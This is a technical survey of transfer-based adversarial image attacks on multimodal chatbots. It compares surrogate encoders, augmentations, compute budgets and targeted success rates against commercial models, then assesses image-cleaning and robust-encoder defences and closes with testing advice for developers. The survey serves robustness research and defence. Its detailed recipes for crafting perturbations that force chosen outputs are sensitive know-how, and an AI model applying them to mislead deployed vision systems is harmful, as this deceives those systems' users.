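Another explanation is that the match between encoders matters more than anything the attacker does to the picture. The same LLaVA study tested this with four encoders and no augmentation. FARE is a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial images while keeping its embeddings close to the original CLIP's. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are large encoders that were also adversarially trained, starting with captioned pictures from the web. The table shows CIDEr scores for captions of COCO photographs at a budget of 8/255, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

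| Encoder used to make the images | CLIP victim | FARE victim | AdvXL-H victim | AdvXL-G victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that attacks transfer well within the CLIP-based and AdvXL families but poorly between them. Images made on FARE badly damaged CLIP's captions, but images made on CLIP hardly affected FARE's. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. The difference probably comes from FARE's adversarial training, which makes FARE harder to fool and may also make it a better surrogate, as with the adversarially trained ResNet-50 described earlier.

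Transfer was also not clearly stronger within the AdvXL family. Images made on AdvXL-H lowered the score by 21 points on FARE and by 15 on AdvXL-G. On a question-answering test, however, images made on either AdvXL model transferred slightly better to the other than to the CLIP-based models.

Sharing a language model did not clearly help the attack transfer between versions of LLaVA. All four versions started from the same language model, and the attack's gradients passed through it, but adversarial images made on CLIP had almost no effect on the AdvXL versions. The four language models were no longer identical by the time of the attack, because each had been trained further alongside its own encoder.

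CLIP was the only encoder in that study without adversarial training, so the results are little evidence about transfer between two ordinary encoders. Zhao and colleagues compared ten ordinary encoders, scoring how well a targeted attack made on one (the surrogate) carried over to the embeddings of another (the victim). When the victim was a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, a CLIP model with the same patch size but different training data scored 0.58, and no other surrogate scored above 0.39. A shared patch size was not enough for a high score. When the victim was the largest DINOv2 model, which has 14-pixel patches, the two smaller DINOv2 models scored 0.38 and 0.51, while CLIP models with 14-pixel patches scored 0.12 and 0.21.

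Patch size also mattered for commercial chatbots. Attacks made with a pair of CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches succeeded on 70% of images on Claude 3.7, compared with 16% for a 16-pixel pair and 6% for a 14-pixel pair. On GPT-4o, the 32-pixel pair did worst, at 79% compared with 96% and 94% for the other two. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder therefore has good reason to mix patch sizes. Li and colleagues had similarly credited part of M-Attack's success to combining encoders with different fields of perception.

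A close match is not essential, however. Yuan and colleagues used only CLIP surrogates against six open chatbots whose encoders came from the CLIP-style, AIMv2 and SigLIP families. FRA-Attack succeeded on 57% to 87% of images against five of them and 28% against the sixth, Gemma 3, so it worked more than half the time against at least one family other than CLIP. These results don't conflict with those of the LLaVA study, because the attacks used three surrogates and twice the perturbation budget, and the victims had no special adversarial training.

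Encoder similarity and augmentation can both matter, because similar encoders share more of the useful gradient signal and averaging over copies makes that signal easier to recover. Similarity can't explain why DI helped so much with LLaVA-1.5 as the surrogate, since the surrogate and victims were the same with and without DI. But the drop from 50% to 9% when M-Attack-v2 was cut from three encoders to one is larger than the gap between most pairs of augmentations, so the choice of surrogates probably matters more than the choice between two reasonable augmentations.

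No experiment has run an attack with and without augmentation on victims with encoders similar to the surrogate's and on victims with different ones. It is therefore unclear whether augmentation mainly helps an attack transfer to a different kind of encoder or mainly strengthens it against a similar one.

### Tiling and variable resolution: untested inferences

Most surrogate encoders take a square image of fixed size. Some chatbots, such as LLaVA-1.6, instead divide a large image into tiles, encode each tile separately, and add a small overview of the whole image. Others, such as Qwen2-VL, vary the number of patches with the size of the image. The studies discussed here do not isolate how either design changes the benefit of random resizing, so the effects described below are inferences from the geometry.

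Shifting a picture moves every detail by the same distance relative to the patch grid, but resizing moves details by different distances. Enlarging a picture by 10% from its left edge moves a detail at pixel 50 by 5 pixels and one at pixel 140 by 14. With 14-pixel patches, details between the left edge and pixel 140 move by every amount up to a full patch, so one resized copy covers many alignments with the grid, while one shifted copy covers only one. If gradients depend on alignment as strongly as Zhao and colleagues suggest, a resized copy should help the attack more than a shifted one.

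Tiling could weaken an attack that was optimised on the wrong range of sizes. Suppose a chatbot doubles a picture's width and height and splits it into four tiles. Each tile then contains a quarter of the picture at twice its original size. M-Attack's crops never cover less than half the picture, so its perturbation was never optimised at that magnification. The overview would still fall within the range used for optimisation. Using smaller crops might not help, because very small crops did worse in Li and colleagues' tests.

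Tiling could also help the attacker, because each tile and the overview provide another chance to mislead the language model. Tiling may have helped DI on LLaVA-1.6 in this way.

With variable resolution, the benefit of random resizing may depend on the picture's exact dimensions. For example, an encoder with 14-pixel patches might round each side of the picture to the nearest multiple of 28 pixels. It would leave a 224-pixel picture unchanged, so random resizing would prepare the perturbation for a change that doesn't happen. It would enlarge a 299-pixel picture to 308 pixels, which moves the far edge by 9 pixels, more than half a patch. Random resizing should therefore be most useful when the attacker doesn't know what size the picture will be when it reaches the encoder.

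## Which combinations are worth their cost?

Recent attacks combine several methods, and many of the added methods increase computing time. On chatbots, using different surrogate encoders and matching several layers of each seems to improve transfer more per second of computing than averaging over more augmented copies of the image. The evidence is uneven because papers rarely use the same number of gradient computations for each combination they compare.

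### One copy or several?

An attacker can resize, dim and mix a single copy of the image in turn, or apply each augmentation to a separate copy and average the gradients. *The Ultimate Combo* calls these serial and parallel composition.

The difference in cost can be large. Suppose method $j$ has $n_j$ settings and the attacker uses all of them. The number of copies is then

$$N_{\text{nested}}=\prod_j n_j,\qquad N_{\text{parallel}}=\sum_j n_j.$$

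Nesting four methods with five settings each takes 625 copies of the image, one for every combination of settings, while running them in parallel takes only 20. Full Admix nests three added pictures with five brightness levels, which makes 15 copies. OPS also nests, and its pseudocode in *The Power of Decaying Steps* applies every sampled transformation to every sampled noise pattern. It then adds one gradient computed with neither, so ten of each would take 101 gradients per step.

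Nesting doesn't have to take this much compute, because the attacker can draw one random setting of each method for every copy. So adding DI to SI's five dimmed copies still leaves five copies.

The order of augmentations also matters in a nested copy. If the attacker turns the picture grey and then pastes in a patch with CutMix, the patch keeps its colours, but if the attacker pastes the patch first, it turns grey too.

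*The Ultimate Combo* found that composing augmentations in parallel transferred better than nesting them, and suggests that nesting many distorts the picture too much. It still nested DI, SI and TI, as earlier attacks had. The result is evidence against nesting many augmentations, but not against nesting two or three mild ones, as attacks on chatbots do when they crop a picture and then change its brightness.

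### Searching for the best combination

*The Ultimate Combo* tested all $2^7=128$ combinations of seven components: greyscale, CutOut (which blanks out a region), sharpening, style transfer, AutoAugment (which picks transformations with a trained controller), Admix, and the trio of DI, SI and TI as a single unit. The best combination used everything except style transfer. It included sharpening even though sharpening had lowered success when added to the trio alone, so an augmentation that hurts a small combination can evidently be useful in a larger one.

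For a larger set of 48 components, the team used a genetic search. It starts with random combinations, favours those that transfer best, mixes pairs of them, and randomly switches components on or off. The best combination it found had 33 components. The table gives average attack success on ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers.

| Combination | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
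|---|---|---|
| DI, SI and TI | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| Noise, dropped patches, DI and TI | 85.0% | 65.4% |
| DI, SI, TI and greyscale | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Best of the 128 | 89.6% | 85.3% |
| Genetic search, 33 components | 92.6% | 91.8% |

Adding only greyscale to the trio gave more than half the improvement of the best of the 128 combinations. The 33-component attack added another 3 points on ordinary victim models and 6.5 on adversarially trained ones. Because parallel composition adds copies as it adds components, some of these gains may come from averaging more gradients.

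The best combination depends on the victim model. In the second row, random noise and dropped patches beat the trio on ordinary classifiers but did 12 points worse on adversarially trained ones.

The search results may slightly overstate how well the two winning combinations work, because the team chose them by their success on victims that it also used in the main test. The evidence that the genetic search finds near-optimal combinations is also weak. On the small problem, the search got within 1% of the best success rate after two generations of 20 combinations. But picking 40 of the 128 possible combinations at random would include at least one of the best six about 90% of the time. With 48 components there are about 280 trillion combinations, so the small test is little help in judging how close the 33-component attack is to the best possible one.

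Adding more augmentations can lower an attack's success. In TA-Bench, adding SI or Admix to the best combination slightly lowered success, and adding DI made SSA less effective when the surrogate was adversarially trained.

### What remains of the classifier methods?

By 2026, the usual attack on a chatbot was quite different from the older combination of DI, TI, SI and momentum, but it still used several of the same ideas.

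| Part of the attack | Typical classifier attack | Typical chatbot attack in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and position | DI's resizing and padding | Random crops enlarged to full size |
| Brightness | SI's five dimmed copies | Sometimes darker and brighter copies with colour changes |
| Gradient smoothing | TI's blur | Usually none |
| Memory of past gradients | Momentum | Varies |
| Surrogates | Often one classifier | Three to five encoders |
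| Loss | Class label | Match with a target image's features |
| Steps | 10 | 300 |

Later attacks still use DI most clearly, in the form of random crops, and a form of SI remains in VIA, the brightness and colour augmentation by Jia and colleagues. Most no longer use TI's blur, although FRA-Attack filters the gradient in a similar way and S4ST still uses TI itself.

Momentum is no longer standard. IAU-FOA, the attack that contains VIA, takes plain sign steps, as does PRAF-Attack, the progressive-resolution attack by Wang and colleagues. O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, uses Adam, an optimiser that includes a form of momentum because it keeps a running average of past gradients. The ablations in these three papers don't test adding or removing momentum. The effect may be small, since momentum alone did little for targeted attacks on classifiers, and a run of 300 small steps already averages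 over many random crops.

### Counting gradients

A simple measure of an attack's cost is the number of encoder gradients it needs for one image:

$$\text{gradients per image}=\text{copies}\times\text{surrogates}\times\text{steps}.$$

IAU-FOA uses five copies, five surrogates and 300 steps, so it computes 7,500 gradients per image, or 7.5 million for a test set of 1,000 images.

| Attack | Copies | Surrogates | Steps | Gradients per image |
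|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI, TI, SI and momentum | 5 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| M-Attack | 1 | 3 | 300 | 900 |
| PRAF-Attack | 1 | 5 | 300 | 1,500 |
| IAU-FOA | 5 | 5 | 300 | 7,500 |
| O-Attack | 10 | 3 | 300 | 9,000 |
| M-Attack-v2 | 10 | 4 | 300 | 12,000 |

The count is only a rough guide to time, because encoders differ in size. A 224×224 image contains 49 patches of 32×32 pixels but 256 patches of 14×14, so an encoder with small patches has far more to process, even before counting its extra layers. The formula also omits the passes that compute the target image's features and any caption processing.

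Measured times are most useful for comparing versions of one attack within one paper, because the relative speed of two attacks can change between papers. Nie and colleagues measured about 283 seconds per image for M-Attack-v2 and 79 for MPCAttack on an RTX 4090 graphics card, so M-Attack-v2 took 3.6 times as long. Wang and colleagues measured 140 and 85 seconds on an A100, a ratio of only 1.6. Different hardware could change both times, but such a large change in their ratio suggests that the software or settings differed too.

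### More crops or more surrogates?

O-Attack shows most clearly how attack success changes with compute. Nie and colleagues varied the number of crops, kept the number of surrogates at three, and averaged success over six commercial chatbots.

| Crops per step | Gradients per image | Seconds per image | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700 | 86 | 71.7% |
| 5 | 4,500 | 145 | 75.2% |
| 8 | 7,200 | 210 | 77.3% |
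| 10 | 9,000 | 245 | 81.4% |

Computing time rises almost in proportion to the number of gradients. For 1,000 images, three crops would take about 24 hours on one GPU, and ten crops would take about 68 hours.

Going from three to five crops added 3.5 points and took 59 more seconds, and going from five to eight added 2.1 points and took 65 more. The last two crops seem to add 4.1 points while taking only 35 more seconds. Averaging can't easily explain that jump. With independent noise, the variance is proportional to $1/K$ for $K$ crops, so it falls by $1/5-1/8=0.075$ between five and eight crops but by only $1/8-1/10=0.025$ between eight and ten, and the last gain should have been smaller than the one before. The ten-crop result appears to come from a larger set of images, which is a more likely explanation for the jump.

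Extra surrogates may be a better use of computation than extra crops. With the default ten crops and a single surrogate, O-Attack needs ten gradients per step and succeeded 60.0% of the time. With three surrogates and three crops, it needs nine gradients and succeeded 71.7% of the time. The 12-point gap is only an estimate of the benefit, because the results seem to come from different sets of images and gradients take different amounts of computation on encoders of different sizes.

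The earlier formula for correlated noise predicts a gap in this direction. Suppose there are $M$ equally good surrogates whose quirks are independent of one another. Averaging over them divides the variance by $M$:

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{K}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two crops on the same surrogate. With $\rho=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, one surrogate with ten crops gives a variance of 0.19, while three surrogates with three crops each give 0.13. Adding crops reduces only the second term in the brackets, while adding surrogates reduces both terms.

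The benefit of using several surrogates depends on their being different. Adding a fourth surrogate to O-Attack required a third more gradients but raised its success only from 81.4% to 82.2%. The new surrogate was another CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, trained on different data from the one already in the set, so it probably shared many of that encoder's quirks. MPCAttack, which mixes CLIP with encoders trained in other ways, matched M-Attack-v2 in the same paper (69.7% against 69.2%) in less than a third of the time. The two attacks also use different losses, so the mix of encoders may not fully explain this result.

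O-Attack gives all surrogates the same crops, while *Omni-Attack* gives each surrogate its own altered copy. With three surrogates and ten copies each, separate crops would give the attack 30 views of the picture per step instead of ten, with no extra gradients. Shared crops have an advantage for O-Attack, however, because it penalises disagreement between surrogates, and with separate crops some of that disagreement would come from the crops. The paper's ablations don't compare the two arrangements.

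### How many steps?

Jia and colleagues varied the number of steps in IAU-FOA, using 100 image pairs on each of six commercial chatbots.

| Steps | Gradients per image | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 69.5% |
| 300 | 7,500 | 85.5% |
| 400 | 10,000 | 82.5% |
| 500 | 12,500 | 84.5% |

The first 200 extra steps were clearly worthwhile. After that, success stopped rising. It fell on all six chatbots at 400 steps, but all six received the same images, so the six drops aren't independent evidence. At 500 steps it had nearly recovered. These figures fit a plateau with some random variation better than steady overfitting.

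The test also suggests that VIA's 18-point gain depends on having enough steps as well as five copies per step. Without VIA, the attack used one copy per step and 1,500 gradients over 300 steps, and it succeeded 67.5% of the time. With VIA but only 100 steps, it used 2,500 gradients and succeeded 69.5% of the time. When compute is limited, then, adding copies while cutting steps may gain very little. A fairer test of the 18-point gain would run the attack without VIA for 1,500 steps, so that it used 7,500 gradients, as many as VIA uses over 300 steps. The extra steps might help the attack or make it overfit, and the published results don't show which.

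### Getting more from each gradient

Some additions take little extra computation because they reuse calculations the attack already makes. An encoder computes its intermediate layers before its final output, so an attack can compare the adversarial and target images at several layers in a single pass.

PRAF-Attack selects intermediate layers whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the final layer's. Removing these layers lowered mean success on five chatbots from 81.4% to 62.8%. O-Attack uses both captions and late layers. In a version without dropout, adding captions alone raised success from 59.8% to 60.7%, and then adding late layers raised it to 71.2%. The order in which researchers add components can therefore change how useful each one appears.

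PRAF-Attack also raises the target image's resolution in stages. It uses a 56-pixel version, enlarged to 224 pixels, for the first 100 steps, a 112-pixel version for the next 100, and the full-resolution target for the rest. This schedule needs no extra gradients. Without it, mean success fell from 81.4% to 77.6%, with drops of one to seven points on the five chatbots. Three stages worked better than one, two, four or five. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each test used only 100 image pairs.

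Wang and colleagues argue that a coarse target keeps the attack from fixing on fine, surrogate-specific details too early. Their tests only partly support this. They shrink and then enlarge the target by copying the nearest pixel, so in the coarsest version every block of four by four pixels has a single colour. This removes texture but adds hard edges between blocks. Smoother resizing avoids those edges, but it made the attack weaker. Perhaps the coarse targets help because they keep strong outlines or add variety to the target.

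The full PRAF-Attack took 109 seconds per image, four more than M-Attack in the same tests. On GPT-5.4, it succeeded 60.8% of the time, while M-Attack-v2 took 140 seconds per image and succeeded 36.9% of the time. In this comparison, richer feature matching achieved a higher success rate in less time than using more crops, although the attacks also used different sets of surrogates by default.

An attacker can also weight the surrogate encoders differently, which adds almost no computation. IAU-FOA gives more weight to encoders whose match with the target has recently improved the most. This raised mean success from 80.0% with equal weights to 85.5%. Random weights reached 81.7%, so some of the gain might come just from varying the weights.

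Changing the step size also adds little computation. The usual update divides each pixel's accumulated gradient by its own size, so every pixel moves a full step. *The Power of Decaying Steps* keeps this divisor from shrinking, so a pixel whose accumulated gradient falls from 2 to 0.5 next moves only a quarter as far. It also shrinks the base step size over time. Across the twelve surrogate and victim pairs on Flickr30K, these changes raised attack success on text retrieval by an average of 4.8 points for SGA and 4.4 for the stronger SA-AET, so their benefit hardly overlapped with that of SA-AET's more varied path.

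On classifiers, the same change helped less when the attack already averaged over many copies. With a ViT surrogate, it raised average success on six victims from 52% to 57% for momentum alone, but only from 94% to 96% for OPS. *The Power of Decaying Steps* attributes the smaller gain to OPS's already stable gradients, but OPS also had only six points left to gain.

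## Do image-cleaning defences remove these perturbations?

The operation behind DI began as a defence. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each picture at random and padded it with black before classifying it, to disrupt any perturbation. All five authors later co-wrote the paper that used almost the same operation as an attack step, where it is meant to make the perturbation withstand such alterations.

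### Random resizing and padding

The defence uses almost the same range of sizes and positions as DI, which gives 12,528 possible versions of each picture. It adds little computation and doesn't require retraining the classifier. On clean pictures that all four tested networks had classified correctly, accuracy with the defence was between 97.3% and 99.3%.

The table shows Inception v3's accuracy under attack, so higher numbers are better for the defender. DeepFool and C&W are attacks that iteratively search for a very small change that causes an error. The attacker had the classifier's weights throughout.

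| Attack | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware of it | Defence, attack optimised over 21 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, budget 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

The middle column makes the defence look more effective than it is. DeepFool and C&W move the image only just across the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push it back. Enlarging the image by a single pixel restored accuracy to 97.8% under C&W. Transfer attacks usually use much more of the allowed perturbation, as the single-step attack does here, and the defence was far less effective against that attack.

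The attack in the last column also used input augmentation, because it optimised each picture over 21 resized and padded copies. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that an attacker doesn't need to cover all 12,528 versions, which Xie and colleagues had considered "computationally impossible". Drawing new random versions at every step and averaging their gradients, as EOT does, reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. The budget was 8/255, and an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The paper concludes that the earlier attack had overfitted to its 21 fixed versions.

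The connection is easy to see in the loss. If the defence applies a random transformation $D$ and the attacker applies a random transformation $T$, the two relevant averages are

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\,L\big(f(D(x)),y\big)}_{\text{loss of the defended surrogate}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{T}\,L\big(f(T(x)),y\big)}_{\text{what augmentation maximises}}.$$

When $D$ and $T$ have the same distribution, these are equal, so an augmented attack on the plain surrogate is also an attack on the defended one. The perturbation may still fail on a different victim model or under a transformation the attacker did not use.

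JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction seem harder to prepare for because they round numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients* avoided this problem by applying the real operation when computing the loss, then computing the gradient as if the operation changed nothing. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used the same method on models that label every pixel, and averaged over ten random transformations. The transformations then gave no extra protection.

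Poor gradient approximations can make a defence look strong. BaRT is a defence that applies many transformations in random order. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), its creators reported accuracy under attack 24 times that of adversarial training, but they tested it with approximate gradients because many of the transformations are not differentiable.

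Randomisation did better against attackers without the weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the second-placed defence combined it with an adversarially trained classifier and scored 0.924 across 156 attacks, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone. But the competition predates DI and TI, both of which made attacks on defended classifiers considerably more successful.

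### Cleaning pictures before they reach a commercial chatbot

Jia and colleagues tested six defences on the same six commercial chatbots they had used to compare augmentations, with 100 image pairs each. Their attack, IAU-FOA, varies brightness and colour in its copies. Among the defences, total-variation minimisation rebuilds a picture so that neighbouring pixels differ less, while ComDefend and DISCO clean pictures with trained neural networks. The table shows average targeted success.

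| Defence | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Colour depth cut to 4 bits | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |
| Average of the six defences | 42.8% | 49.5% | 68.8% |

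No defence stopped IAU-FOA on more than half of the pictures. The simple median filter did nearly as well as DISCO, while JPEG compression hardly helped.

Cutting the colour depth to four bits probably does so little because rounding usually turns a change of 16 into one of 17. Four bits allow 16 levels, which are 17 apart if they are evenly spaced from 0 to 255, so a change of 16 moves 16 out of every 17 starting values to the next level.

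A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of the nine in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Suppose a perturbation adds vertical stripes of +16 and −16 to a flat grey area. If the stripes are one pixel wide, six of the nine values come from the neighbouring stripes, so the filter reverses every stripe. If they are two pixels wide, six of the nine have the centre pixel's value, so the filter changes nothing. Enlarged crops might encourage coarser patterns, which the filter can leave intact, but varying brightness and colour gives no obvious protection against it.

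On average, IAU-FOA kept 80% of its original success under the defences, compared with 72% for MPCAttack and 67% for M-Attack-v2. It is unclear whether IAU-FOA's augmentation explains this advantage, because the three attacks also differ in their losses and in how they weight the five surrogates they share. There was also no run that tested IAU-FOA under a defence without its brightness and colour changes.

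IAU-FOA's higher share may not mean that its perturbations are more durable. Suppose each attack's strength follows a bell curve across pictures, an attack succeeds when its strength is above some threshold, and cleaning weakens every attack by the same 0.54 standard deviations. Starting from the undefended rates, success would fall to 70% for IAU-FOA, 48% for MPCAttack and 43% for M-Attack-v2, all within two points of the measured averages. A stronger attack would keep a larger share of its successes despite equal weakening because it has more pictures well above the threshold.

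Jia and colleagues do not report how much cleaning worsens the chatbots' answers about ordinary pictures. The effect could be serious for small print or fine detail. They also measure only whether the reply matches the attacker's target, so a defence can count as successful even if the chatbot still describes the original picture wrongly.

### How much noise is enough?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether their images still worked after they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget on that scale is 0.063, over twelve times as large. In an ordinary image file, the noise typically changes a colour value by about one level out of 255.

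The noise had almost no effect. Leaving out the two InstructBLIP victims, whose results were unstable between runs, these are the average rates at which images made on InstructBLIP produced the chosen word:

| Augmentation | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| DI | 28.0% | 26.9% |
| Printed words | 44.6% | 45.5% |

The plain attack survived noise as well as the augmented ones, so the test can't show that augmentation helps a perturbation survive, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that augmentations that add meaning make attacks more robust. The attacks rank in the same order with noise as without it. The blur test described earlier was even milder, so it provides even weaker evidence.

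Stronger noise can help. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* added uniform or Gaussian noise to images before giving them to a version of LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder. The attacker had the model's weights and averaged the loss over noisy copies, using a range of noise that covered the defender's. Even so, the defender's noise raised LLaVA's performance on attacked images from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and largely preserved its performance on clean ones. It also raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71.

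This seems to contradict the result for random resizing, where averaging defeated the defence completely. The researchers say noise does not protect against fully adaptive attackers with access to the whole model, so their averaged attack was probably not the strongest possible. They recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who don't know how images are preprocessed. They did not test it against images transferred from other models with DI or random crops.

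### Encoders trained to resist attacks

Another defence replaces the vision encoder with one trained on adversarial images. The same study trained versions of LLaVA with several such encoders and attacked each version with full access to its weights at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Caption scores are average CIDEr over two datasets, and question scores are average accuracy over four.

| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
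|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also adversarially trained | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on adversarial versions of captioned web images, without the later ImageNet training that AdvXL-G received. It lowered performance on clean images by about four CIDEr points and three accuracy points. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, barely reduced clean captioning performance, scoring 100.0 on clean images and 44.2 under attack. Some of this better result may come from its size.

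The loss of accuracy is larger for reading text in pictures than it is on average. On TextVQA, which tests this skill, accuracy on clean pictures was 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 22.6% with AdvXL-G. A developer whose users upload receipts or screenshots should therefore measure text reading separately.

Adversarial training doesn't protect a chatbot whose image encoder is vulnerable to attack. Applying it to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP lowered the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strong attack still reduced performance to about zero.

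Robust encoders also helped against targeted attacks in a test with 25 photographs, three target captions and 10,000 attack steps. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP produced the target caption almost every time. FARE partly resisted the attacks at a budget of 4/255 but failed against most at 8/255. The two versions with AdvXLCLIP-L resisted most attacks and still captioned the pictures well.

An attacker who has the model's weights should do at least as well as a transfer attacker with the same budget, so the scores under attack should understate how well the models resist transfer attacks. In the study's earlier transfer test, images made on ordinary CLIP hardly affected the models with robust encoders. However, the attacks on commercial chatbots use a budget of 16/255, twice the largest in these tests, and often use several surrogate models.

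### What should a developer test?

A high success rate in a transfer test proves that a model has a weakness, but a low one may only mean that the attack was poor. Cheng and colleagues' plain attack from LLaVA-1.5 rarely worked until they added augmentation, so a developer who tried only the plain attack would have thought the victim models were almost immune. A useful test therefore needs strong augmentation, enough steps, and several surrogates with different encoders.

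*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends designing an attack after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. For a chatbot that cleans its pictures, this means including cleaned versions of the picture among the attack's augmented copies. Developers have their own model's weights, so they can also attack it directly, which avoids mistaking poor transfer for robustness. The paper also suggests running many attacks and counting the best result for each picture. If two attacks each fool a model on 40% of pictures, together they could fool it on 40% to 80%.

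Random defences also need repeated trials, because an attacker may be able to send the same picture again. If an image gets past the defence 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that it gets through at least once in five attempts is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. Averaging the model's output over several random versions of the picture would reduce this variation. Xie and colleagues used 30 versions in the competition, but running a large chatbot 30 times per picture would be expensive.
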